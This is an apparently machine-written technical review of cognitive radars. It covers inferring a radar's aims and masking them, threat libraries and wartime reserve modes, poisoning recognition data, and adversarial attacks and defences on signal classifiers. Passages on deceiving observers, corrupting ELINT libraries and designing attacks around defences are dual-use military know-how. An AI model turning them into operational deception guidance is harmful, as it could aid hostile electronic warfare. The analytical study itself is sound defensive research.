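In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019) adapted a test that economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases are consistent. They use "cognitive radar" to mean one that adjusts to what it observes to get the most out of limited resources.

Suppose two drones fly near such a radar. In each period k, the drones choose how erratically to fly, and the radar chooses how precisely to measure each of them. The pair of numbers αₖ describes the drones' flying and is called the probe. The pair βₖ holds the two precisions and is the radar's response. An erratic drone is expensive to measure, so α works like a list of prices. The radar has a consistent aim if a single function U, which increases with both precisions, explains every choice:

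βₖ maximises U(β) subject to αₖ · β ≤ 1,

where αₖ · β is the total cost and 1 is the budget.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that such a function exists exactly when some numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ satisfy

φₛ − φₖ − λₖ αₖ · (βₛ − βₖ) ≤ 0 for every pair of periods k and s.

Here φₖ is the value to the radar of response k, and λₖ is the value of a little more budget in that period. The inequalities mean that the value another response would add is never more than the value of the extra budget it would use. The observer can use a standard linear program to check whether a solution exists, without guessing the form of U.

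For example, a radar might respond to the probe (1, 2) with (1, 0) and to the probe (2, 1) with (0, 1). Each response uses the full budget of 1 in its own period but would need 2 in the other, so neither was available when the radar chose the other. The inequalities hold with φ₁ = φ₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. One aim that fits is to maximise total precision, U = β(1) + β(2), because the radar always puts its whole budget into the drone that needs less of it per unit of precision.

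Now suppose the responses are (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Each again uses the full budget of 1 in its own period, but would use only 0.5 in the other. In the first period, the radar could have chosen (0.5, 0) with half the budget left over, so it must value (0, 0.5) more. The second period implies the opposite. In symbols, φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −0.5λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −0.5λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −0.5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no single aim explains the data.

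A consistent record also makes it possible to predict the radar's response to a new probe. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) does this by finding all the responses that would keep the record consistent. If the radar with responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) next faces the probe (1, 3), the only such response is (1, 0), and a jammer could prepare for it.

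### A deliberately second-best response

*How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) considers the problem from the radar's point of view. The observer's inequalities usually have many solutions, and an observer who wants a single answer would probably pick one near the middle of the set. The radar therefore adjusts its responses until the values of φ and λ that correspond to its true aim lie near the edge.

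The distance from the edge is the margin M. It is the smallest number that, added to the left side of every inequality, brings them all up to at least zero. The radar chooses a masking level η between 0 and 1 and solves

minimise Σ [U(βₖ*) − U(βₖ)] subject to αₖ · βₖ ≤ 1 and M ≤ (1 − η)M*,

where βₖ* are its best responses and M* is their margin. At η = 0 there is no masking, and at η = 1 the margin is zero. (One paragraph of the 2022 paper reverses this scale, but the formula and the graphs agree with it.)

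The two drones show what this costs. Let the true aim be U = √β(1) + √β(2), which rewards precision on both drones but with diminishing returns. For the probes (1, 2) and (2, 1), the results are:

| | Response to (1, 2) | Response to (2, 1) | U in each period | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | (0.67, 0.17) | (0.17, 0.67) | 1.225 | 0.31 |
| Half the margin | (0.57, 0.21) | (0.21, 0.57) | 1.219 | 0.15 |
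| No margin | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.155 | 0 |

The middle row uses the slope of U to compute the margin, as does *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (2021), a shorter first version by the same three authors. Halving the margin lowers U by about 0.5 per cent, while removing it lowers U by 5.7 per cent. Small deviations have little effect on U because it is nearly flat around its maximum.

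With no margin left, the radar gives the same response to both probes. The observer's test still finds a consistent aim, because a radar aiming for equal precision on both drones would respond in exactly this way. In this example, masking therefore misleads the observer about the radar's objective but doesn't hide that the radar is optimising something.

Pattanayak and colleagues simulated 50 random probes with four components each. They tested two aims, the sum of the square roots of the precisions and the sum of their squares. The loss grew with η for both, but at the same masking level the deviations were about ten times smaller for the sum of squares.

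That second result is weak evidence because the algorithm assumes diminishing returns, but a sum of squares has increasing returns. With probes (1, 2) and (0.5, 1), the best responses for the sum of squares are (1, 0) and (2, 0), which makes the left side of one of Afriat's inequalities 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The true aim therefore breaks the inequalities even without masking, so its margin has no clear meaning.

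In another simulation, the radar divided its beam between four targets. The observer knew the radar's aim and tried to work out its resource limit. Masking again led to larger losses as η rose. Pattanayak and colleagues describe the losses as small, but they measure them in units of U, which do not translate into metres of tracking error or missed targets.

### Noisy measurements

An observer who measures the responses with error cannot expect the inequalities to hold exactly, so the detector finds the smallest adjustment that would make them hold. The observer concludes that the radar has no consistent aim only if this adjustment exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the distribution of the measurement noise and limits the probability of wrongly rejecting a consistent radar to a chosen level γ.

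The radar now takes its loss of U, subtracts a weight times the probability that the detector would reject its true aim, and minimises the result. It estimates this probability by simulating the observer's noise. To find better responses, it shifts all of them at once by small random steps, tries the opposite steps, and moves in whichever direction gave the better result.

In simulations with γ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger weight raised both the probability of rejection and the radar's loss. The radar had to deviate more to mislead a detector with a lower γ, because such a detector rejects only on stronger evidence.

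However, this probability assumes that the detector checks only the radar's true aim. The detector accepts any aim that fits, so this is not its real error rate. If the radar always gives the same response, another aim fits perfectly, and the detector still rejects it with a probability of at most γ. The simulations therefore show how poorly the true aim explains the data, but not how often the observer would miss a cognitive radar.

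The simulated noise was also strong. When all four prices are mid-range, each component of the best response to the square-root aim is about 0.19, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.55. An observer facing this much noise would probably struggle to learn the aim of an unmasked radar too.

### Hiding the sensing plan

*Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to mode switching. The simulated radar has ten states, each a range of signal strength relative to interference and noise, and four actions: fine scanning, coarse scanning, fine tracking and coarse tracking. Each action carries a penalty and leads to each possible next state with a set probability. Without an adversary, the best plan assigns one fixed action to each state, and an observer who records enough states and actions can work out the plan.

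Fisher information measures how much the observations reveal about an unknown quantity. If each of N independent observations carries information I, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1/(NI). Jain and colleagues make the radar's controller keep both its costs and this information low. When there are several unknowns, the information is a matrix, and they use its determinant as a single measure.

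The less information the radar gave the observer, the more its operating cost changed. Under a plan that changed the cost by about 20 per cent, the radar chose coarse tracking 95 per cent of the time when the signal was weakest and 70 per cent when it was strongest. In the strongest state, it chose each of the other actions about 10 per cent of the time. The observer's estimates of the transition probabilities were less accurate than under a rival method that makes the radar's behaviour as random as possible.

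This plan is the average of the plans from 200 runs with different random starting points. Some of its randomness may come from the averaging, because runs that settle on different fixed actions would look random once combined. According to their formula, when the transition probabilities are fixed, the information depends only on how much time the radar spends in each state. So the controller can reduce the information by making some states rare, without choosing its actions at random.

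This kind of masking only delays the observer. Halving the information per observation doubles the number of observations needed for the same precision, so a radar that follows one plan for months may still reveal it. The observer must also know the radar's state, which here depends on signal strength inside the radar's own receiver.

### Observers that allow for several aims

A multifunction radar may change its aim along with its mode. Feng, Jiang and Tang (2024), in *Deep Multi-Intentional Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Multi-Function Radar Inverse Cognition*, estimate several aims at once. Their simulated radar chooses a block of adjacent frequency channels and a transmit power, with 150 combinations in all. Its reward is

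R = w₁ × signal quality + w₂ × bandwidth − w₃ × power,

with a large penalty if the signal is too weak. The weights are (5, 1, 5) for search, (1, 5, 5) for avoiding interception and (1, 1, 5) for sharing the spectrum with others.

The method starts with several guessed rewards, each in the form of a neural network. It estimates how likely each recorded sequence of actions is under each reward, refits the rewards using these probabilities as weights, and repeats. It assumes that the radar usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones:

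P(a | s) ∝ exp(bQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after action a in state s, and a larger b means fewer poor choices.

With 1,000 sequences from each task, a model with a single reward predicted 48 per cent of actions wrongly. The model with several rewards predicted 7 per cent wrongly and matched every sequence to the correct task. A recurrent network trained on labelled examples matched the sequences equally well but predicted 14 per cent of actions wrongly.

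In a separate test on one task, the observer misread up to 30 per cent of the actions at random, and the reward estimate worsened only slightly. Feng and colleagues did not test deliberate deviations, which may do more damage than random errors, just as deliberately omitted pulses can.

Most later work has also been on the observer's side. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a target learns a simulated radar's reward while the radar chases it. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) estimates what an adversary has inferred about its target. *Inverse Quickest Change Detection* (2026) addresses the radar's detection strategy and cites masking as related work. Earlier, Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler (2022) extended the economic test in *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* to check whether several radars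 are working together. A network would have to mask its radars' responses jointly to hide their coordination.

### What each side has to know

Afriat's test assumes that the radar's aim stays the same throughout the record. The responses (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) fit no single aim, but they are optimal for a radar whose aim depends only on the second drone in the first period and only on the first drone in the second. An ordinary change of priorities can therefore make a rational radar fail the test. An observer using the method of Feng and colleagues might recover both aims, given enough data.

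The observer must also measure the radar's responses. An intercept receiver cannot measure precision directly, so it would have to estimate the radar's precision from the bandwidth, power and timing of the pulses, which the radar could disguise by the methods described earlier. For the beam-sharing case, Pattanayak and colleagues assume that every target carries a receiver and can estimate how much of the beam it gets.

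The observer also needs to know the budget. Krishnamurthy justifies the linear budget as a cap on the radar's tracking precision, but a fixed cap can let the radar measure more precisely when the target moves less predictably, while the linear budget makes it measure less precisely. Suppose a target drifts at random along a line, and the cap keeps the variance of its predicted position from falling below 4. If the variance of the target's steps doubles from 1 to 2, tracking becomes less precise, so the radar can raise its measurement precision from 1/12 to 1/4 before it reaches the cap. Under the linear budget, it would have to halve its measurement precision. The test has a version for nonlinear budgets, but the observer still has to know the budget's form.

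The radar also needs to know a lot. In the 2022 method, it receives the whole batch of probes before it chooses any response, but a real tracking radar must respond to each manoeuvre before it sees the next. To mislead the noisy detector, the radar must also know the distribution of the observer's measurement errors. Pattanayak and colleagues extend the masking to other inference methods, but the radar must know which one the observer uses.

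They also assume the observer does not know about the masking, and leave a game between two informed sides to future work. Krishnamurthy's 2025 account of the method does not add an informed observer either.

In the two-drone example, suppose such an observer knows that the aim has the form U = a√β(1) + √β(2) and wants to find a, the importance of the first drone. If the radar is unmasked, the observer can calculate a from its response to (1, 2), where the first precision is 4a² times the second. With partial masking, the responses generally still depend on a, so an observer who knows the masking rule could calculate them for many values of a and pick the value that best matches the observed responses.

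Full masking hides more. For any a between 0.5 and 2, the best single response to both probes is (0.33, 0.33), so even an informed observer learns only that a lies in this range. But with many different probes, a radar that always gives the same response has to choose one that stays within its budget for every probe. It then leaves part of the budget unused most of the time, which lowers its performance and lets an observer who knows the budget see that it is holding back.

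## Threat libraries and modes never seen before

Masking hides a radar's purpose while it is in use. An operator can also leave some modes switched off until a war begins, so that nobody has recorded them before then. How well this works depends on how a receiver compares a new signal with its threat library, and on how fast the receiver's owner can update the library.

### Scoring a signal against the library

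A library entry describes one mode of a radar as a set of ranges, usually for frequency, pulse width, pulse interval and scan. Scan is the way the antenna sweeps its beam, which a receiver can measure because the pulses get stronger whenever the beam passes over it. This invented library has two entries:

| Entry | Frequency (MHz) | Width (µs) | Interval (µs) | Time per sweep (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
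| Coastal radar | 9,350–9,450 | 0.8–1.2 | 950–1,050 | 2.0–3.0 |
| Missile radar | 9,420–9,600 | 0.8–2.0 | 700–980 | 1.0–2.5 |

A simple receiver could score each entry as follows. Let dᵢ be the distance by which measurement i falls outside the entry's range, or 0 if it falls inside, and let σᵢ be the tolerance for measurement error. The score is

D = Σ (dᵢ/σᵢ)²,

and the receiver accepts the entry if D is 4 or less. With tolerances of 5 MHz, 0.05 µs, 5 µs and 0.2 s, four signals give four different outcomes:

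| Outcome | Radar transmitting | Frequency (MHz) | Width (µs) | Interval (µs) | Sweep (s) | D, coastal entry | D, missile entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | coastal | 9,400 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0 | 32 |
| Wrong match | missile | 9,402 | 1.0 | 998 | 2.4 | 0 | 26 |
| Ambiguity | missile | 9,430 | 1.0 | 970 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| No match | missile | 9,500 | 1.0 | 1,100 | 2.2 | 200 | 576 |

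A wrong match is the most dangerous outcome, because the receiver reports a harmless radar and gives the crew no reason to doubt it. When there is no match, the crew at least learns that something unlisted is transmitting. But a network that can only output one of the two known types cannot report that there is no match. If it picked the closer entry, it would label this missile radar as a coastal one.

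Widening the missile entry to start at 9,400 MHz and allow intervals up to 1,100 µs would cover the unlisted signal, but the ordinary coastal radar would then match both entries.

### Wartime reserve modes

A wartime reserve mode is a radar mode that the operator avoids using in peacetime so that no threat library contains it. It might use a different frequency, pulse interval or waveform. Unlike a gradient attack, it requires no surrogate model or knowledge of the receiver, and the radar's designers can choose it for good performance. However, crews can't practise openly with it, and the other side can record it as soon as the radar uses it.

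The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994) already cites a policy memorandum from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on radar modes never seen before.

The best public example of a possible reserve mode comes from early 2022, when American F-35 fighters were collecting radar signals near Ukraine. According to Colonel Craig Andrle, a wing commander quoted in Defense News (2023), an F-35 failed to identify an air-defence system that intelligence already knew was an SA-20. He said it was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". The aircraft flagged the unidentified object, and personnel updated the data and loaded them back into the jet.

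The aircraft found no match for the system, rather than mistaking it for something harmless. Andrle's explanation was also tentative, since an incomplete entry for an ordinary mode could have had the same effect. The article does not specify how long the update took or how the aircraft recognises radars.

An operator can't be sure that a reserve mode is secret just because the radar has never transmitted it. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) lists examining foreign equipment as a common source of data for threat libraries, alongside ELINT, imagery and open sources. Engineers with access to the radar might find the mode in its software.

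### Reprogramming after a new intercept

The 2021 manual divides reprogramming into four processes. The Air Force first detects a change in a signal, using analysts or software that flags unusual intercepts. Engineers then assess the effect on each of its systems through analysis and laboratory tests. If new data would help, a reprogramming centre prepares them, and units receive them in the last process. The centre can also recommend different tactics or new hardware, or decide that no action is needed.

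In an emergency, the centre stops all other work and operates around the clock. An urgent change should reach the field within 72 hours, while routine changes wait for the next scheduled update.

Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that a fix could take weeks to months during the Cold War, but that forces now need one within days or hours. It also reports that the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing had in some cases halved the time needed to reprogram waveforms. Those waveforms appear to be for disrupting enemy systems, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly libraries can be updated.

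In an exercise in early 2024, the wing received an emergency request about a new, complex emitter and had to update the mission data files, which tell an aircraft how to recognise the signals around it. In Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, the official account, the wing's commander says such an update must take less than three hours. The account links fast updates directly to reserve modes but doesn't report how long this one took.

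Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reports that the wing can now update more than 30 systems within three hours instead of quarterly. The wing looks after over 70 systems of very different ages (Breaking Defense, 2023). In September 2024, DefenseScoop (2024) still described updates in under three hours as a goal of the wing's new commander. The three-hour figure is therefore better evidence of a goal, and perhaps of what some systems allow, than of routine practice.

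A demonstration with an E-3G, an airborne surveillance aircraft, was even faster. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that specialists on the ground analysed the aircraft's data, corrected the file and sent it back within an hour, while the aircraft was still flying.

Even an hour may be too long against a radar that changes its behaviour during a battle. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study, that the Air Force needs to reprogram in seconds to minutes. They explain that the Air Force designed its existing process for threats that changed slowly.

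Some problems require new software as well as new data. For example, a new library entry won't help if the sorter mistakes a staggered radar for two emitters before the comparison begins. Software can take far longer to change than data. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a fiscal year 2025 report by the Pentagon's test office, describes a version of the aircraft's software that had not reached the field more than 45 months after its first test flight. That version contained many changes and had stability problems, so a small correction to a sorter may not take as long.

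### Learned recognition in service

None of these official accounts describes a neural network identifying radars aboard an operational aircraft. In the account of the 2024 exercise, the wing's chief engineer mentions machine-learning tools as a way to speed up decisions in future. Vedula and colleagues describe cognitive electronic warfare, in which an aircraft learns and adapts to new threats in flight, as a goal the Air Force has not yet reached.

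Companies and the trade press have been more optimistic. In 2018, Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* reported that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning algorithms to help the US Navy's EA-18G jamming aircraft deal with unknown radars. The aim was to move them into the fleet around 2025, but there appears to be no public confirmation that this happened. In December 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* described AI as revolutionising the field through autonomous threat detection and rapid countermeasures. Such statements do not measure how well a system works in service.

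In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Colonel Larry Fenner, the wing's commander and a potential customer, says of the automation tools he saw at a trade show in December 2024, "I'm not sold yet". He was looking for tools to prepare mission data on the ground, not to recognise radars in flight.

A military that used learned recognition successfully might keep it secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that nobody has fielded it.

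A network could also be harder to update than a table. An analyst can write a table entry from a few good intercepts, but a network may need many examples of a new mode, and tests to check that it still recognises the old ones.

### Allowing the answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition lets a network label a new signal as unknown before anyone updates its training data. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-constraint...*, tested this on individual radars rather than radar types. They had pulses from three radars at each of four frequencies. They trained the network on 10,000 pulses from each of two radars and used the third as the unknown.

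The network turns each pulse into a list of features and scores the list against a centre for each known radar. Training rewards correct names, and it also pulls each radar's features together and pushes the centres apart, which leaves space for unknown radars. At one frequency, the network rejected 95.4 per cent of unknown pulses with these extra terms in the loss and 78.1 per cent without them.

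Xu, Hu and colleagues set each known radar's thresholds at the 5th and 95th percentiles of its training pulses' scores. The network assigns a new pulse to the radar with the highest score only if that score lies between the radar's two thresholds. Otherwise, it labels the pulse unknown. The rule therefore rejects about a tenth of the known radars' training pulses.

They trained and tested a separate network at each frequency:

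| Frequency (MHz) | Known pulses identified (%) | Unknown pulses rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15,800 | 89.8 | 95.4 |
| 15,920 | 89.8 | 84.9 |
| 16,220 | 93.8 | 76.9 |
| 16,340 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Average | 91.8 | 87.6 |

A simpler network, which rejected a pulse if its confidence was below a fixed threshold, identified 90.1 per cent of known pulses but rejected only 66.8 per cent of unknown ones.

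These results come from just one unknown radar and may not apply to others. Its pulses were also obviously shorter, at 8.7 µs compared with 9.8 µs for the known radars. This difference remains in the input because the method pads shorter pulses with zeros to a common length. Learning pulse length would not have helped the network tell the two known radars apart, since they shared it, but an unknown radar with the same pulse length might still be harder to reject.

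Changing frequency can also make a known radar look new. In a separate test without an "unknown" option, a network trained on all three radars at 15,920 MHz identified 98.6 per cent of pulses at that frequency and 90.4 per cent at 16,220 MHz, but only 68.2 per cent at 16,340 MHz and 65.1 per cent at 15,800 MHz. Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the data's frequency offsets, which were the same at 15,920 and 16,220 MHz. Part of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from how the receiver processed the signals.

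### False alarms and missed threats

Narrower limits catch more unknown radars but reject more known ones. The right balance depends partly on how common unknown radars are. Suppose a receiver classifies 1,000 emitters, of which 10 are missing from its library. At the average rates in the study, it would flag about 9 of the 10, along with up to 81 of the 990 known emitters, so as few as about one in ten alarms would be for an unknown radar.

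A crew that gets so many false alarms may start to ignore them. But if designers widen the limits to reduce the alarms, the receiver will mistake more missile radars in reserve modes for familiar radars. The receiver could instead wait for several pulses before deciding, but that delays the warning. Waiting would help if the network's errors were independent, but pulses from one radar are similar, so the network may misidentify most of them in the same way.

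An adversary could exploit this choice by sending harmless but unfamiliar signals until the crew ignores the alarms or the designers relax the limits. The study did not test signals designed to get past its thresholds. An attacker can adjust a perturbation until the network classifies the signal as a known radar, whereas a reserve mode only differs from the training data.

### Corrupting the library

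Libraries and training sets come partly from intercepts, so a radar's operators can corrupt them by transmitting misleading signals while others are recording. The missile radar in the invented library could spend peacetime transmitting at the ordinary coastal radar's settings, 9,400 MHz with an interval of 1,000 µs. If analysts knew from imagery which radar was at the site, they would extend its entry to cover those settings. The coastal radar would then match both entries and constantly trigger ambiguous warnings. Without imagery, analysts might file the recordings under the coastal radar, and a network trained on them would learn the wrong name.

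The Air Force manual allows reprogramming centres to guard against the first mistake by asking intelligence analysts whether new parameters are "a true capability or mode" of the radar. The centres start work without waiting for the answer, which saves time if the radar really is using a reserve mode. The answer can still stop a false entry if it arrives before the update goes out, but a three-hour deadline would leave little time for that.

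Public research has mostly studied a simpler problem, training data with random mistakes in the labels. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SEI-SHIELD*, used recordings of communication radios, 16 in one dataset and 4 in another. They replaced up to 60 per cent of the training labels with other names chosen at random, then tested the networks on correctly labelled signals. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

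| Wrong training labels | 16 radios, ordinary training | 16 radios, SEI-SHIELD | 4 radios, ordinary training | 4 radios, SEI-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.7 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| 10% | 78.3 | 95.5 | 86.9 | 96.8 |
| 30% | 77.2 | 91.3 | 77.6 | 93.0 |
| 50% | 64.8 | 73.7 | 24.9 | 89.8 |
| 60% | 41.9 | 55.4 | 40.3 | 78.6 |

With ordinary training, mislabelling a tenth of the recordings lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points. The exact figures are uncertain because all the experiments used a single random seed. For the four radios, ordinary training gave higher accuracy with 60 per cent of the labels wrong than with 50 per cent.

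SEI-SHIELD first trains a network without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same signal. It then finds each recording's 20 nearest neighbours and discards the recording if fewer than 40 per cent of them share its label. Finally, it restores some discarded recordings when a classifier trained on the remaining ones predicts the same labels for them. Without this last step, accuracy on the 16 radios was only 64.9 per cent even when every label was correct, because the filter had discarded too many good recordings.

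Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite deliberate poisoning of the training data as one reason for their work, but they tested only random errors, which they describe as a worst case. Random errors are much easier to find than deliberate ones. With 16 radios and 30 per cent of labels wrong, each wrong label appears on only 2 per cent of a radio's recordings. If the features group the radios well, about 2 per cent of a mislabelled recording's neighbours will share its label, so the filter will discard it.

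A deceptive radar can make the labelling errors consistent. If analysts give the same wrong name to every pulse from a missile radar, each recording's neighbours will carry that name too, and the filter will keep them all. The results on random errors are therefore only weak evidence of how well such a method would resist deliberate deception.

Stricter filtering could also remove the recordings a library most needs. If a new mode has eight or fewer recordings, at most seven of each recording's 20 nearest neighbours (35 per cent) can come from that mode. If the other neighbours have different labels, the filter will discard the recording even though its label is correct.

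### RAND's study of practicality

In another RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (completed no earlier than October 2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Attackers need detailed knowledge of the target system and may have no practical way to alter what its sensors receive, and a cheaper method often works better.

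In the study's scenario, a force hides a valuable asset from cameras, imaging radar and signals intelligence. To test concealment from cameras, the researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. Patterns added digitally to test images had reduced detection almost to zero, but the printed ones stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve them.

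In tests on imaging radar, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles lowered the detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining brought it back to 56. The researchers expect software fixes for military AI to take days to weeks to develop and hours to distribute.

The signals test used a network that identified speakers from voice recordings. Its accuracy was 82 per cent on the original recordings and 70 per cent after an adversarial attack. Adding static reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. But the researchers had computed the adversarial changes against a different network, one that transcribes speech, so the comparison understates what an attack on the speaker network itself could do. They acknowledge that attacks on audio were improving quickly and that some already worked over the air in laboratories.

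Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues explicitly excluded ELINT from their study, partly because public voice recordings were easy to obtain and let them keep the report unclassified. They also left deception with decoys and false alarms for later work. These omissions matter because a radar has advantages over the Jeep. It generates the signal that the receiver measures, and its pulse intervals do not shrink with distance the way a printed pattern does.

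The finding about simpler tricks is little reassurance to an ELINT service either, because reserve modes and deceptive peacetime transmissions are such tricks and require no knowledge of the network. The study gives more reason to avoid relying on carefully computed perturbations than to stop worrying about deception in general.

The paper's warning about the knowledge attackers need still applies to those perturbations, although its own evidence is mixed. In a test on small photographs, an attack with full access to the network cut accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent. An attacker without access to the network's design or training data still cut it to 18 per cent. The researchers suggest that the attacker's model closely resembled the target because the photographs were so uniform. An attacker's model of a secret radar receiver would probably differ more from the real one.

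The study also recommends combining different sensors, since an attack on one rarely works on the others. The F-35 case supports this advice, because the aircraft could not identify the SA-20 from its signals but other intelligence already had.

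## Defences and what they have been shown to do

Most published defences try to make a network less sensitive to carefully computed perturbations. Researchers have tested nearly all of them on communication signals. An attacker who knows about a defence can often design an attack that gets past it, so test results depend heavily on whether the attack took the defence into account.

### Training on the worst perturbation

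Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the loss small on the signals as they are. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each signal that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner search is an attack on the network in its current state, usually by projected gradient descent. The outer step trains the network on the resulting perturbed signals. The search then runs again, because the updated network has different weak points.

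Adversarial training makes the network rely on a few strong features rather than many faint ones, which limits how far small changes can shift its scores. In the earlier example, changes of 0.01 to all 240 numbers in a pulse shifted the score for the right class by 1.2. If the score depended on only 24 of those numbers, with the same weights, the shift would be at most 0.12. Faint features help the network classify unaltered signals, so accuracy on those signals usually falls. Networks that identify individual transmitters would probably lose the most accuracy, because hardware fingerprints are faint.

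Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Design method for signal modulation recognition oriented to adversarial robustness*, tried to reduce this cost. Their network distinguishes 18 simulated shortwave communication modes. During training, they blend random pairs of signals into new ones, λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, and weight the two labels in the same proportions, which gives the network more varied examples. They also replace the usual loss with

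max(0, 1 + s_wrong − s_right),

where s_right is the score of the right class and s_wrong is the highest score of any other. This loss reaches zero only when the right class leads by at least 1, which pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training signals.

These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Unaltered signals | Single-step attack | 7-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
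| Ordinary | 92.3 | 19.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Adversarial, single-step | 84.2 | 51.6 | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| Adversarial, 20-step | 86.5 | 56.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial, 20-step, with both changes | 90.7 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 48.7 |

Averaged over the three attacks, the new method was 7.07 percentage points more accurate than ordinary 20-step adversarial training. On unaltered signals, it was 1.61 points less accurate than the undefended network. The blending and the new loss each helped little alone. Under the 20-step attack, accuracy was 43.6 per cent with only the blending, 40.7 per cent with only the new loss, and below 50 per cent with both.

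The network trained on single-step attacks resisted them fairly well but failed against the 20-step attack. If it had been tested only on single-step attacks, it would have looked almost as good as the network trained on the stronger attack.

For an ELINT receiver, the limit on the perturbation δ would have to allow every change to the signal that still lets the radar do its job. Training cannot help if a missile radar transmits exactly as a coastal radar does, because the same input then has two correct labels.

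### Attacks designed around the defence

A defended network g may be vulnerable to different perturbations from those that fool the original network f. If researchers compute a perturbation δ* that maximises the loss of f on an input x with correct label y, then feed x + δ* to g, they measure L(g(x + δ*), y). An attacker who knows the defence would instead maximise L(g(x + δ), y) over δ, and that maximum is at least as large and may be far larger. An adaptive evaluation repeats the search against the complete defence.

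In simulations by Wen and colleagues, the receiver's filter more than halved the success of standard attacks but hardly affected an attack designed to pass through it.

Published defences have often failed because they make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the network. Rounding every sample, for instance, gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack stalls. The attacker can get past this by computing the gradient with a smooth approximation of the rounding step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven.

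According to the critical review *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), such failures have made researchers sceptical of new defences, but researchers have judged new attacks more leniently. One example is the 2023 attack on radar waveform classifiers, which was not compared with random noise.

Zhao and colleagues' adversarial training adds no separate filter or detector for an attack to bypass, so running projected gradient descent on the trained network is close to an adaptive test. They don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations for each network, but the collapse of the single-step network under the 20-step attack suggests they did. A stronger search might still lower the 48.7 per cent.

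An earlier defence was tested only against an attacker who did not know about it. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) describes a method that estimates the strength of the perturbation in a signal, then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. The estimator identified the correct level 72 per cent of the time, out of four that included no attack, and most of its errors were by one level. Under the strongest single-step attack, the defence raised accuracy from about 10 to about 60 per cent. The attacker had full access to the original network, but not to the retrained classifiers or the estimator. An adaptive attacker could look for a perturbation that the estimator would classify as no attack, which would send the signal to the classifier least prepared for it.

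The defence lost most of its benefit when Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler switched to DeepFool, an attack that moves a signal towards the nearest class boundary until the label changes. The defence trained on single-step perturbations improved accuracy against DeepFool by only 8 percentage points. When they retrained it on DeepFool perturbations, accuracy reached 57 per cent at high signal-to-noise ratios.

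A defence that never sees an attack during training should depend less on the type of attack. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, place a denoising network in front of the classifier. They mix clean signals x with random noise n,

xₜ = tx + (1 − t)n,

and train the network to recover x. In use, it treats an incoming signal as if it were slightly noisy and outputs the clean signal that it judges most likely.

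Liu and colleagues tested a denoiser and adversarial training based on projected gradient descent on a classifier of 24 communication modulations. Under the strongest DeepFool attack, accuracy was 60.1 per cent with the denoiser and 30.2 per cent with adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave similar results. Both attacks move a signal barely across a class boundary, so a denoiser can easily undo them. Under attacks using projected gradient descent, accuracy with the denoiser was only 37 to 42 per cent. The denoiser also damages clean signals. The classifier recognised 70 per cent of them at the chosen denoiser setting and 80 per cent at a gentler one.

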